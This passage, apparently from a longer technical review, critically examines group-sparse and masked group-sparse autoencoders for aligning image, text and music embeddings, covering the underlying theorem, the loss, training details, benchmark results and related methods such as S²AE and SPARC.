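That full recovery depends on K = 1. With more active latents, the guarantee becomes very weak. Suppose that both codes have 32 equal weights on nearly perpendicular directions. Each weight is then $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18, and each code's weights add up to about 5.7. For a pair with a similarity of 0.3, the proof guarantees only that some pair of directions, u and v, one from each code, has a cosine of at least 0.3/32, or about 0.009. That is well below the 0.044 typical of random directions in 512 dimensions, so it isn't evidence that u and v have related meanings. The guaranteed inner product of the codes is about 0.0003, a thousandth of the similarity between the embeddings. The true overlap could be much larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A Top-K encoder that keeps only 32 latents would also remove an overlap this small, because the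 caption's new weight on u would be the smallest of its 33 weights and would be dropped.

The size of the new dictionary is a bigger problem. The construction adds up to one direction for every training pair. COCO has about 330,000 images, so with one caption per image, a dictionary of 8,192 directions could grow to about 338,000. At that size, much simpler constructions also work. One could give each pair its own two directions, x and the part of y at right angles to x, rescaled to length one. Every embedding would then have an exact code with at most two active latents, and the codes of each pair would have an inner product equal to x · y. This dictionary has 2n directions, less than twice as many as the theorem's, and achieves more alignment without assuming any sparse structure. But it only stores the training pairs. The theorem doesn't rule out that every shared dictionary is of this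 kind, so it doesn't show that a compact or meaningful one exists.

The proof also doesn't require x and y to have the same content, only a positive dot product. If photographs also have positive similarities with the wrong captions, say 0.1, applying the same steps to shuffled captions would produce a dictionary that aligns every photograph with a wrong caption. Retrieval and classification require the right caption to overlap more than the wrong ones do, but the theorem sets no limit on the overlap between unmatched codes. Once the caption uses u, its code overlaps with that of every photograph that uses u, whatever the photograph shows.

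The choice of shared direction in the example is also arbitrary. One could just as well have kept y = (0.6, 0.8) whole and split x into 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6), which would have made the caption's direction the shared one. A third reading is that x and y are the image and text directions for one concept, in which case neither split describes the model. All three readings fit the same two vectors, so the theorem can't show whether training misses shared directions or the modalities use different ones. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the modalities use different directions and say that Kaushik's group implicitly assumes identical ones.

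The theorem indirectly supports the claim about training. The old direction v remains in the enlarged dictionary, so the caption still has its old, split code, which reconstructs it just as exactly with one fewer latent. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't favour the shared code, and a tight limit on active latents favours the split one. But the matching pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* learned many shared features without being trained to share them. The implicit bias that Kaushik and colleagues attribute to reconstruction training therefore comes partly from encoders that choose all their latents at once.

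Kaushik and colleagues note that the theorem still applies if a trained SAE's codes are slightly inexact, with a similarly small error in the new decomposition. In that case, the proof requires the reconstructions, rather than the original embeddings, to have a positive dot product. The theorem also has no bias terms, whereas an SAE subtracts a bias before encoding, which can make a positive dot product between two embeddings negative.

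### The group-sparse loss

Since reconstruction doesn't reward sharing, Kaushik and colleagues add a penalty that does. For a photograph's code z and its caption's code w, the group-sparse loss is

$$\mathcal L_{gs}(z,w)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

Each latent adds to the loss the length of the two-dimensional vector formed by its weights in the two codes. Suppose the photograph has one active latent, with weight 3, and the caption has one, with weight 4. If these are different latents, the loss is 3 + 4 = 7. If they are the same latent, it is √(9 + 16) = 5. A sum of absolute weights would be 7 in both cases and a sum of squares would be 25, so neither would favour sharing a latent.

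A small weight adds almost nothing to the loss if the other code already uses the same latent. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 on an unused latent, but only √(9.01) − 3 ≈ 0.002 on one that has weight 3 in the other code. The two weights don't have to be equal, which is sensible because a caption may emphasise something that takes up little of the photograph. Sharing latents can reduce the loss by at most 29 per cent, because the loss is √2 times the sum of one code's weights when the two codes are identical, and 2 times that sum when the same weights are on separate latents.

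The worked example shows which dictionaries give a lower loss. The third row of the table adds an alternative that the theorem doesn't cover, in which a single direction halfway between the two embeddings represents both.

| Dictionary | Code of x | Code of y | Total squared error | Group-sparse loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | 1 on (1, 0) | 1 on (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 2 |
| Theorem's construction | 1 on (1, 0) | 0.6 on (1, 0) and 0.8 on (0, 1) | 0 | 1.97 |
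| One merged direction | 0.89 on (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 on (0.89, 0.45) | 0.4 | 1.26 |

The loss is slightly lower for the theorem's construction than for separate directions, and far lower for the merged direction, although merging loses a fifth of each embedding's squared length. The outcome therefore depends on how heavily training weights the loss against the reconstruction error, and Lee, Kwon and colleagues calculate the weight at which merging gives the lowest total. The theorem proves that the dictionary it describes exists, but not that minimising this loss finds it.

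The loss also differs from CLIP's contrastive training in using only matched pairs, so no term pushes apart the codes of a photograph and an unrelated caption. A latent that is active for nearly every photograph and caption would reduce the loss without helping to match them. Only the reconstruction error discourages the SAE from using its sparsity budget on such latents.

### Group lasso and group sparse coding

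The formula comes from statistics. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, studied regressions in which several input variables belong together, such as the set of yes-or-no variables that represents a categorical factor. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, selects these variables individually. It often keeps more factors than necessary, and its selection can depend on how the analyst coded the categories. The group lasso instead penalises the sum of the lengths of the coefficient vectors, one vector per factor, an approach Yuan and Lin credit to work by Bakin in 1999. This penalty treats all directions within a factor alike but favours setting the factor's whole vector to zero, so factors enter or leave the regression as a unit.

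Bengio, Pereira and colleagues (2009) applied the same idea to dictionary learning in *Group Sparse Coding*. They described a photograph by about 3,200 small patches and wrote each patch as a non-negative sum of dictionary entries. With an ordinary penalty, each patch has a sparse code, but different patches use different entries, so the photograph as a whole uses almost the entire dictionary. With the group penalty, once one patch uses an entry, using it in other patches of the same photograph adds little to the penalty. In their published example, each entry was used either throughout the photograph or not at all.

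Their solution for a single entry shows how evidence passes from one member of a group to another. Let $\mu_i$ be the dot product of the entry with the part of member i that the other entries leave unexplained, set to zero if it is negative. For an entry of length one, the best weights are

$$\alpha=\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\|\mu\|}\right)_{+}\mu$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. Take a group of two, a photograph with μ = 0.8 and a caption with μ = 0.3, and let λ = 0.5. The ordinary penalty subtracts 0.5 from each value separately, which leaves the photograph with a weight of 0.3 and the caption with none. The group penalty compares λ with the joint length, √(0.64 + 0.09) ≈ 0.85, and multiplies both values by 0.41, so that the photograph gets 0.33 and the caption 0.12. The caption keeps the concept because the evidence in the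 photograph is strong.

Bengio and colleagues evaluated their codes by classifying photographs into 20 classes. The ordinary penalty did best when the dictionary could be very large, and the group penalty did better when the dictionary had to be small. Treating all images of a class as one group worked better still for small dictionaries. Kaushik and colleagues use groups of only two members, a caption and the photograph or piece of music it describes. More recently, Liao (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, used structure within images to train an SAE and reported an average gain of 2.37 per cent in monosemanticity scores across both modalities.

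At test time, the group sparse coding of Bengio et al. solves for the codes of all members of a group together, so each member's code can depend on evidence from the others. An SAE encodes a caption without access to any photograph. Because the group-sparse loss acts only during training, the encoder has to learn weights that activate matching latents for a caption and its photograph when each is encoded separately.

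Top-K limits the loss further. A latent outside the caption's top K has zero weight in the caption's code and gets no gradient from it, so the loss can't directly pull a caption towards a latent that only its photograph uses. It can only shrink weights that are already active. The loss's gradient with respect to a weight $z_i$ is $z_i/\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$, which equals 1 if only one code uses the latent and 0.71 if both use it equally. Weights on unshared latents therefore shrink faster, and those latents are more likely to fall out of the top K and make room for others. Both modalities share an encoder, so an update from the photograph can also change how strongly a latent responds to the caption.

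### A training step

Kaushik and colleagues call an SAE trained with the loss a group-sparse autoencoder (GSAE), and one trained with both the loss and random masking a masked group-sparse autoencoder (MGSAE). For the MGSAE, a training step on a matched pair (x, y) goes as follows:

1. Subtract a learned bias $b_0$ from the photograph's embedding and a different learned bias $b_1$ from the caption's.
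2. Multiply both results by the same encoder matrix, add the same offset b, and set negative values to zero.
3. Choose a random subset of latents and set them to zero in both codes.
4. Keep the K largest remaining values in each code.
5. Multiply both codes by the same decoder matrix, and add $b_0$ to the photograph's reconstruction and $b_1$ to the caption's.
6. Update all the parameters to reduce the total loss:

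$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\|y-\hat y\|^2+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{gs}(z_x,z_y)$$

The GSAE skips step 3. Step 2 matters because the group-sparse loss can push values to zero, so a code may have fewer than K active latents. Kaushik and colleagues point out that the method extends to more than two modalities, with one square per modality under each square root. It could also use unmatched data, with the group-sparse term applied only to inputs that have a partner. They leave testing this to future work.

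The separate biases may remove a good part of the split. In the simple picture of the modality gap, each image embedding is a shared part s plus a fixed vector g, and its caption's embedding is s − g. With $b_0=g$ and $b_1=-g$, the encoder receives s in both cases and produces identical codes, even without a group-sparse loss. A single bias would leave the difference of 2g for the dictionary to represent. Real image and text embeddings also differ in spread and shape, so separate biases can't remove the whole gap.

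In the equations that Kaushik and colleagues give, the standard SAE has a single pre-encoding bias, while their GSAE has two and also uses a different loss. They report no run with two biases and λ = 0, so one can't tell how much of any improvement comes from the biases and how much from the loss. Using two biases also requires knowing each input's modality.

### Why a shared mask might help

Kaushik and colleagues introduced the mask to reduce dead latents and encourage sharing. Under Top-K, the reconstruction loss updates only the selected latents. With a mask rate of 0.2, the mask removes about 6 of the 32 latents that Top-K would have selected at each step. Top-K then selects the latents with the next-highest activations, so the loss updates those instead.

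The mask helps latents close to the cut-off much more than those far from it. A latent with a positive value that ranks 40th for some input is selected if the mask keeps it and removes at least 8 of the 39 above it, which happens about 43 per cent of the time. For a latent ranked 50th, the probability is 0.4 per cent. The mask should therefore keep weak latents from dying, but it is unlikely to revive one that ranks in the thousands for every input. The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues doesn't have this limitation.

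Both codes get the same mask, so masking never removes a shared latent from one code but not the other. If the codes were masked independently at a rate of 0.2, a shared latent would be available to only one of them in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of steps. In those steps the SAE would have to represent the concept differently in the two modalities, which the method is meant to prevent.

A common mask may also merge separate latents. Suppose that an SAE has one latent for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in captions, and that their directions overlap. In 16 per cent of steps, the mask removes the photograph latent and keeps the caption latent. The caption latent may then be the best remaining match for a photograph of a dog, and if Top-K selects it, it is trained on that photograph. Over many steps, it could learn to respond to dogs in both photographs and captions. This mechanism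 is plausible but not established, because Kaushik and colleagues didn't train a model with the mask but without the group-sparse loss.

In the experiments, the group-sparse variants had fewer dead latents than the standard SAE, and the MGSAE usually had the fewest. Sharing latents across modalities could in principle have increased the number of dead latents, because representing "dog" once instead of twice frees a latent, which goes dead if it doesn't come to represent another concept.

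### Choosing λ and the mask rate

The main experiment with images and text used CLIP embeddings of CC3M, with K = 32. Kaushik and colleagues tried λ = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and chose 0.05, the largest value that didn't push the average number of active latents below 32. They tried mask rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 next, and chose 0.2 because it left the explained variance close to that of the GSAE. For CLAP embeddings of music and captions, the same rules gave λ = 0.05 and a mask rate of 0.1. They trained for 25,000 steps on images and text and for 10,000 on music and text, and took the learning rate from a scaling law by Gao and colleagues.

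These rules are based on sparsity and reconstruction, not on the number of shared features or zero-shot accuracy, so the settings are less likely to have been tuned to produce the reported gains in alignment. But neither rule tests whether the latents shared by photographs and captions have the same meaning in both.

With λ = 0.05 and two codes that each have 32 weights of 0.18, the penalty term is roughly 0.57 if the codes share no latents and 0.40 if they share all of them. Full sharing would therefore lower the total loss even if it raised the pair's combined reconstruction error by up to 0.17, or about 8 per cent of the two embeddings' total squared length. So the loss can favour sharing even when it makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate, but not the merged direction in the worked example, which loses 20 per cent.

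Kaushik and colleagues used milder settings, with λ = 0.01 and a mask rate of 0.05, for SigLIP 2, AIMv2, and a sweep over dictionary sizes and values of K on CLIP. The penalty is five times weaker than in the main CLIP experiment, and the mask removes only one or two of the 32 winning latents per step. Differences between these runs and the main experiment may therefore come from the settings as well as from the embeddings.

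## What group-sparse autoencoders found in image, text and music embeddings

Group-sparse training improved the match between the codes of photographs and captions in almost every test that Kaushik and colleagues ran. In some tests it recovered most of the accuracy that a standard SAE loses, but in others it recovered very little. For images and text, they trained the SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/16 embeddings of CC3M. For music and text, they embedded 30-second clips from JamendoMaxCaps, a collection of captioned music, using a version of LAION's CLAP model tuned for music. Both models produce 512-dimensional embeddings, and each SAE had 8,192 latents and K = 32.

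### Zero-shot accuracy on images

The first test was zero-shot classification with sparse codes in place of embeddings:

| Input to the classification | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Top-K SAE | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.303 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.657 | 0.277 | 0.178 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.587 | 0.166 | 0.185 |
| GSAE | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| MGSAE | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.373 |
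| Original CLIP embeddings | 0.916 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

Replacing CLIP's embeddings with standard Top-K codes lowers accuracy by 26 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 27 on CIFAR-100 (similar small images in a hundred classes) and 38 on ImageNet. The MGSAE recovers 71, 51 and 18 per cent of those losses, respectively. The GSAE accounts for most of the improvement, and the mask adds another two to three points.

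All the SAEs in the table use the same kind of embeddings, so at least part of the mismatch between codes comes from the autoencoder rather than CLIP. The recovery is largest where the classes are broad. One suitable latent shared by the codes of a photograph and a class description may be enough to tell a frog from a truck. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a shared latent for "dog" does little to identify the right class there.

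The large remaining gap on ImageNet is hard to interpret, because two codes may fail to match either because the SAE lost the information or because it put the same information in different latents. Classifying with the reconstructed embeddings would help to separate these cases, because reconstructions can be similar even when their codes use different latents, if the dictionary directions overlap. Kaushik and colleagues don't report this test. They also don't report explained variance, although they used it to choose the mask rate, so it is unclear whether the extra sharing made the reconstructions worse. Lee, Kwon and colleagues later studied that question.

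Some of the rows aren't strictly comparable, so the Top-K row is the fairest baseline. CLIP's developers reported the CLIP figures and may have used different class descriptions, so wording could explain part of the gap between CLIP and the sparse codes. The Matryoshka SAE is a ready-made model from Zaigrajew and colleagues, who trained each SAE on only images or only captions. Kaushik and colleagues also cut its codes to 32 active latents at test time, far fewer than Zaigrajew and colleagues used in their own transfer test.

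### Music and text

The codes came much closer to the original embeddings on music. GTZAN is a set of clips in ten genres, NSynth contains single notes played on different instruments, and FMACaps tests retrieval of a piece of music from its caption.

| Input | GTZAN genres (accuracy) | NSynth instruments (accuracy) | FMACaps (mean reciprocal rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Top-K SAE | 0.376 | 0.265 | 0.023 |
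| GSAE | 0.705 | 0.303 | 0.050 |
| MGSAE | 0.672 | 0.354 | 0.061 |
| Original CLAP embeddings | 0.710 | 0.339 | 0.075 |

The most striking result is on GTZAN, where the GSAE recovers nearly all of a 33-point loss. In retrieval, the harmonic mean rank (one divided by the mean reciprocal rank) improves from 43 with standard codes to 16 with the MGSAE, compared with 13 for the original embeddings.

On NSynth, the MGSAE codes classify notes more accurately than the original embeddings, by 1.5 percentage points. A code can't contain information that the embedding lacks, but it can leave out parts that interfere with matching audio to text. The average offset between the two modalities is an obvious candidate. The GSAE and MGSAE subtract a separate learned bias from each modality, so a fairer baseline would be CLAP embeddings with each modality's average subtracted. The original embeddings also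 classify only a third of the notes correctly, so the sparse codes have less fine detail to lose than on ImageNet.

For music, the mask raises accuracy by five points on NSynth but lowers it by three on GTZAN. GTZAN has only 1,000 clips, so the drop is about 33 clips, and a different training run might reverse it.

### Where the additional shared latents come from

For the main CLIP and CLAP experiments, Kaushik and colleagues published their counts of active latents only as bar charts, in which the MGSAE has the most shared latents and the fewest dead ones. They give exact numbers for two other image–text models and for CLIP embeddings of COCO:

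| Embeddings and training data | Autoencoder | Images only | Text only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, CC3M | SAE | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| | GSAE | 1,286 | 2,140 | 6,584 | 2,278 |
| | MGSAE | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| AIMv2, CC3M | SAE | 232 | 231 | 2,152 | 9,673 |
| | GSAE | 185 | 192 | 3,572 | 8,339 |
| | MGSAE | 185 | 216 | 3,910 | 7,977 |
| CLIP, COCO | SAE | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
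| | GSAE | 625 | 541 | 6,987 | 39 |
| | MGSAE | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |

On SigLIP 2, the MGSAE has 3,766 more shared latents than the standard SAE, 3,383 fewer dead latents, and only 383 fewer one-modality latents. So the additional shared latents seem to come almost entirely from latents that were dead in the standard SAE. The pattern is the same on AIMv2. On COCO, the standard SAE had hardly any dead latents, and the number of image-only latents fell by 1,515 instead.

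On COCO, one-modality features seem to turn into shared ones. On SigLIP 2, the method adds shared features and leaves most of the one-modality ones in place, as one would expect if those features carry information specific to images or to text. But the SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 runs used the milder penalty, and a stronger one might have removed more of them. The counts also can't be used to trace individual latents, because each row comes from a separate training run.

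Doubling the number of shared latents did little for SigLIP 2's accuracy:

| Input | SigLIP 2: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | AIMv2: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.918 | 0.608 | 0.451 | 0.963 | 0.739 | 0.443 |
| GSAE | 0.922 | 0.629 | 0.477 | 0.972 | 0.799 | 0.493 |
| MGSAE | 0.906 | 0.628 | 0.481 | 0.970 | 0.802 | 0.522 |
| Original embeddings | 0.939 | 0.739 | 0.686 | 0.976 | 0.858 | 0.745 |

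On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of standard SigLIP 2 codes was already within about two points of that of the original embeddings, and the MGSAE did slightly worse than the standard SAE. On ImageNet, the standard codes fell well short of the original embeddings, but the MGSAE gained only three points with SigLIP 2, compared with eight with AIMv2. With codes from the COCO-trained SAEs, the MGSAE raised accuracy from 0.547 to 0.820 on CIFAR-10 but only from 0.189 to 0.247 on ImageNet.

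The number of shared latents is therefore a poor guide to how well codes match. The standard SAE on COCO shares 65 per cent of its dictionary and reaches an accuracy of 0.189 on ImageNet, while the one on SigLIP 2 shares 26 per cent and reaches 0.451. The models and training data differ, but a measure of alignment shouldn't be so much higher for the less accurate SAE.

The SigLIP 2 baseline on ImageNet also looks odd. It is 0.686, identical to CLIP's and almost ten points below the 78.2 per cent that Tschannen and colleagues report for a SigLIP 2 model of this size. Simpler class descriptions or a copying error could explain the shortfall. If the true figure is higher, the sparse codes lose more than the table shows.

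Kaushik and colleagues also used monosemanticity scores to check whether the inputs that activate a latent resemble each other. They measured this resemblance with other encoders, CLIP's RN-50 model for images and text and Microsoft's CLAP model for music. The GSAE had a larger share of high-scoring latents than the standard SAE, and the MGSAE had a larger share still. On COCO, the improvement was clearest when comparing text with text and images with text. The scores cover the whole dictionary and a dead latent scores zero, so reviving dead latents improves the result even if the other latents are no more coherent. OpenAI also trained RN-50 and the model under study on the same image–text pairs with the same loss, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

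### Sparsity, dictionary size and repeated runs

To see whether the gains depend on K = 32 and an expansion factor of 16, Kaushik and colleagues trained all three autoencoders on CLIP embeddings at nine combinations of the two. They used the milder settings, λ = 0.01 and a mask rate of 0.05. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy for the standard SAE and then for the MGSAE:

| Expansion factor | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 64 |
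|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.287 → 0.309 | 0.335 → 0.381 | 0.357 → 0.435 |
| 8 | 0.295 → 0.321 | 0.322 → 0.371 | 0.326 → 0.436 |
| 16 | 0.276 → 0.314 | 0.295 → 0.361 | 0.304 → 0.399 |

The MGSAE scores highest in every comparison, and the GSAE always scores between it and the baseline. The MGSAE improves on the baseline by 2 to 4 points at K = 16 and by 8 to 11 points at K = 64. Even the best result, 0.436, is 25 points below the score of the original embeddings.

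The expansion factor makes little difference at K = 16, which fits Kaushik and colleagues' conclusion that it hardly matters. At K = 64, however, the standard SAE's score drops from 0.357 to 0.304 as the dictionary grows from 2,048 to 8,192 latents, possibly because a larger dictionary has more room for separate image and text versions of a concept.

The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, which is a weakness because dictionaries vary so much between seeds. The sweep partly makes up for this. The MGSAE beat the standard SAE in all nine comparisons, which would happen only about once in 500 tries if the two were equally good. The sweep also seems to contain an accidental repeat. The standard SAE uses neither λ nor a mask, so its run with K = 32 and an expansion factor of 16 should repeat its run in the main experiment. The two runs scored 0.295 and 0.303. One pair of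 runs is weak evidence about random variation, but it suggests that a seven-point gain is real and that the one- and two-point differences between the GSAE and the MGSAE are less certain.

In the same pair of experiments, the penalty's strength matters little. The GSAE beats the standard SAE by 4.6 points with λ = 0.01 and by 5.1 points with λ = 0.05. Either a weak penalty is enough, or much of the gain comes from something that doesn't depend on λ, such as the separate biases for images and text.

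### The blonde-hair classifier

Kaushik and colleagues gave two examples of uses for a better-aligned dictionary. The first is the blonde-hair classifier, which they trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as hair colour. They named the dictionary directions with the same kind of vocabulary as SpLiCE, and listed the seven whose dot products with the classifier's weight vector θ are largest.

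The ranking follows from the sparse sum. If $x\approx\sum_i z_iw_i$, then the classifier's output is

$$\theta\cdot x\approx\sum_i z_i\,(w_i\cdot\theta)$$

so a direction with a large $w_i\cdot\theta$ pushes the output towards "blonde" whenever its latent is active.

With the MGSAE, the seven names were "beautiful blonde" (twice), "blond girl", "golden retriever", "britney spears", "blonde woman" and "young blonde". With the standard SAE, they were "beautiful blonde", "golden retriever", "cactus", "polar bear", "bleach", "heron" and "Australian shepherd". The MGSAE names make sense, but they also reveal a shortcut, since most of them refer to women and earlier work had found that gender and blonde hair are correlated in CelebA.

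The example supports only a limited conclusion about whether the MGSAE finds better concepts, because the two lists also depend on how directions are named and ranked. The names come from text embeddings, so if a direction in the standard SAE responds only to images, its nearest phrase may be nearly arbitrary, even if the direction picks out something sensible, such as pale hair. Naming directions by the photographs that activate them most might have given some of the standard SAE's directions more sensible names. The ranking also ignores each latent's activation, $z_i$. A latent for polar bears can have a large dot product with θ and still contribute nothing to the classification of any portrait, because portraits never activate it. Ranking by the average of $z_i(w_i\cdot\theta)$ over the portraits would remove such entries from both lists.

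This example also covers only one attribute, on one dataset, with one trained dictionary of each kind, and the reader judges the lists by eye. It shows that text-based naming can go badly wrong with a standard SAE. Measuring how often that happens would require a scored test over many attributes with known shortcuts.

### Steering a music search

In the second example, Kaushik and colleagues edited the search query "A peaceful song" by changing its code. The candidate results were the clips in MusicBench, another collection of captioned music.

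1. They named the directions of the MGSAE trained on CLAP, this time from a list of 20,000 common words, and found one called "violin".
2. They encoded the query as a sparse code.
3. They added 0.5 to the violin latent for a weak edit, or 1.5 for a strong one.
4. They decoded the result and retrieved the most similar clip.

Without an edit, the top clip had no violin. With the weak edit it had a violin in the background, and with the strong edit the violin was the main instrument. Latents named after genres ("reggae", "jazz") and other instruments ("organ", "fiddle") reportedly work in a similar way.

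Decoding is linear, so the edit amounts to adding a multiple of one vector to the query. If that vector and the reconstructed query both have length one and are at right angles, the strong edit gives a result with a cosine of 0.83 to the violin direction. The search is then mostly for violin, and the peaceful song has little influence. The weak edit is more interesting because its cosine is only 0.45.

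Kaushik and colleagues don't show the same edit with a standard SAE, or with CLAP's own text embedding of "violin" in place of the dictionary direction. The second comparison would matter more, because they chose the direction for its similarity to that embedding. The example shows that a direction in the MGSAE's dictionary can move a text query towards the right audio, but it gives no evidence that group-sparse training was necessary.

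### Groups of image patches

Liao, Yang and Wei use group sparsity for a different purpose in their structured sparse autoencoder, S²AE. They study Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a language model that also accepts images. At each layer, the model has a vector for every image patch and every piece of text, rather than one embedding per image. A standard SAE processes each patch separately, and the patches that activate a latent often form scattered fragments. For example, a latent for a park bench might also respond to the grass.

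S²AE first divides each image into regions. It treats two patches as close if they attend strongly to each other, on average over all layers, and are near each other in the picture, and then merges close patches step by step. Let $s_j^g$ be the length of the vector of latent j's activations on the patches of region g. With G regions and N latents, training adds two penalties to the reconstruction loss:

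$$\mathcal L_{group}=\frac1G\sum_{g}\sum_{j}s_j^g,\qquad \mathcal L_{excl}=\frac1N\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{g}s_j^g\Big)^2$$

Both penalties treat an activation as on or off. The group penalty works like the group-sparse loss and favours using the same latents throughout a region, while the exclusive penalty favours different latents in different regions. For example, with two regions of four patches each, a latent that is active on all four patches of a region has $s_j^g=\sqrt4=2$ there. If one latent covers both regions, its term in the exclusive penalty is (2 + 2)² = 16. If each region has a separate latent, the two terms add up to 2² + 2² = 8.

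Kaushik and colleagues pair each photograph with its caption, whereas here every group lies within one image and no term in the loss connects an image to a text. The GSAE also has no counterpart to the exclusive penalty, which pushes regions apart.

Liao and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs with K = 256 on layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. They measured how well the patches that activate a latent match a region by dividing the overlap by the combined area. S²AE raised the average at layer 15 from 0.516 to 0.594. It used about 180 to 215 active latents instead of 256 and still explained over 99 per cent of the variance. However, the regions in this measure come from the same clustering method that the training penalties use, so the rise shows mainly that the penalties work as designed. Comparing the patches with outlines drawn by people would be a stronger test.

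When Liao and colleagues trained with one penalty at a time, the exclusive penalty had the larger effect. It raised the overlap with regions from the standard SAE's 0.524 to 0.568, but it also lowered the similarity between codes for patches in the same region from 0.199 to 0.080. The group penalty alone changed little, with an overlap of 0.522 and a similarity of 0.211. With both penalties, the overlap was 0.555, but the similarity was 0.153, which is still lower than in the standard SAE.

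The effect across modalities is more relevant to the question of shared features. Liao and colleagues had one model describe the image regions that activate a latent. A second model summarised the image side and the text side and judged whether the two summaries agreed. In the table, each arrow shows the change from the standard SAE to S²AE, and the last column is the product of the other two.

| Layer | Features with both an image and a text meaning | Share of those whose meanings agree | Agreeing features as a share of all |
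|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.772 → 0.721 | 0.294 → 0.337 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.770 → 0.482 | 0.327 → 0.366 | 0.25 → 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.681 → 0.404 | 0.322 → 0.348 | 0.22 → 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.656 → 0.549 | 0.308 → 0.319 | 0.20 → 0.18 |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where S²AE does better at every layer. But S²AE also has fewer features with both an image and a text meaning at every layer, and at three of the four layers the two meanings agree for a smaller share of all its features. Many features became image-only, and at layers 10, 15 and 20 these were less monosemantic than the standard SAE's. The remaining shared features may be more consistent partly because the less consistent ones are no longer among them.

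Even in the standard SAE, only about a third of the features that respond to both modalities have matching meanings. One S²AE latent responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. These figures depend on a language model's judgement and come from inside a different kind of model, so they don't carry over to CLIP directly. Kaushik and colleagues count any latent that is active for both images and text, but these examples show why such a latent needn't be a shared concept.

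The phrase "group SAE" has another meaning. In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, an online post, the groups consist of latents, and the penalty encourages each group to span a subspace, as representing the days of the week in a circle would require. The results were discouraging because it was hard to tell real multi-dimensional features from ordinary ones that happen to be correlated.

### Other autoencoders with shared latents

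The GSAE has one decoder matrix, so a shared latent has the same direction for images as for text. Several related autoencoders impose a common code but give each modality its own decoder. They don't assume a common direction, so their success is not evidence that one exists.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) replaced the penalty with a rule that the codes for matched items must use the same latents. It was trained on three sets of embeddings of the Open Images collection: CLIP's image embeddings, CLIP's text embeddings, and those of DINO, an image encoder trained without text. Each set has its own sparse encoder. To choose the shared latents, SPARC adds up the three encoders' outputs for a matched item and picks the K latents with the largest sums. A second loss term penalizes errors in reconstructing the other sets' embeddings from one set's code.

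To compare meanings, they took the 50 test items that activate a latent most in each set and measured the overlap of their labels. The average overlap was 0.80 with SPARC, 0.73 without the second loss term, 0.26 with that term but a separate Top-K choice for each set, and 0.17 with separate choices and no second loss term. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the shared Top-K choice. But sharing the choice also makes a high score easier to get, because matched items can only activate latents from the same list. The shared choice depends on all the embeddings of an item together, so it isn't available when someone searches with a caption alone. Compared with separate choices, it also reduced the variance explained from 0.73 to 0.66 for CLIP's images and from 0.87 to 0.73 for its text.

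In the version with neither the rule nor the second loss term, 86 per cent of latents were active in all three sets, slightly more than in SPARC, but the label overlap was only 0.17. Nothing in its training connected the three encoders, so a latent could be active in all three sets while standing for unrelated things in each.

In *VL-SAE*, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to learn a single set of concepts, each activated by both similar images and similar texts. Their encoder uses distances so that embeddings with similar meanings activate similar latents, and each modality has its own decoder. They used the resulting codes to interpret how vision-language models align images with text. They also applied them to zero-shot classification and to reducing hallucinations, such as mentions of objects that aren't in the image.

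*SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, used shared latents to connect an image encoder to a language model that had been trained independently of it. One loss term pushes the correlation between each latent's activations on images and on their matching captions towards 1, and the correlation between different latents towards 0. Another term separates unmatched images and texts, which the group-sparse loss doesn't do. The connected system scored 0.56 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, while the best of seven other ways of joining the same two models scored 0.51. The system also includes a later stage that feeds the original image features back in, so the score doesn't show how much the shared latents contributed.

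## The view that shared features carry the alignment and one-modality features carry the gap

An autoencoder with a separate decoder for each modality can share codes without sharing directions. Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that CLIP and similar models do share directions. They say shared features align a photograph with its caption, while one-modality features encode information specific to images or text and produce the modality gap. They think standard SAEs blur this distinction.

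### The Iso-Energy Assumption

Like the analysis behind SpLiCE, the argument assumes that a photograph and its caption are both generated from the same sparse list c of concept strengths. It adds the assumption that the strengths are independent of one another. One function turns the list into a photograph and another turns it into a caption. Both functions are smooth and locally invertible, so a small change in any concept's strength changes both the photograph and the caption. The job of CLIP and an SAE is to recover c from either one. Real captions fit this model poorly because they leave out most of what a photograph shows.

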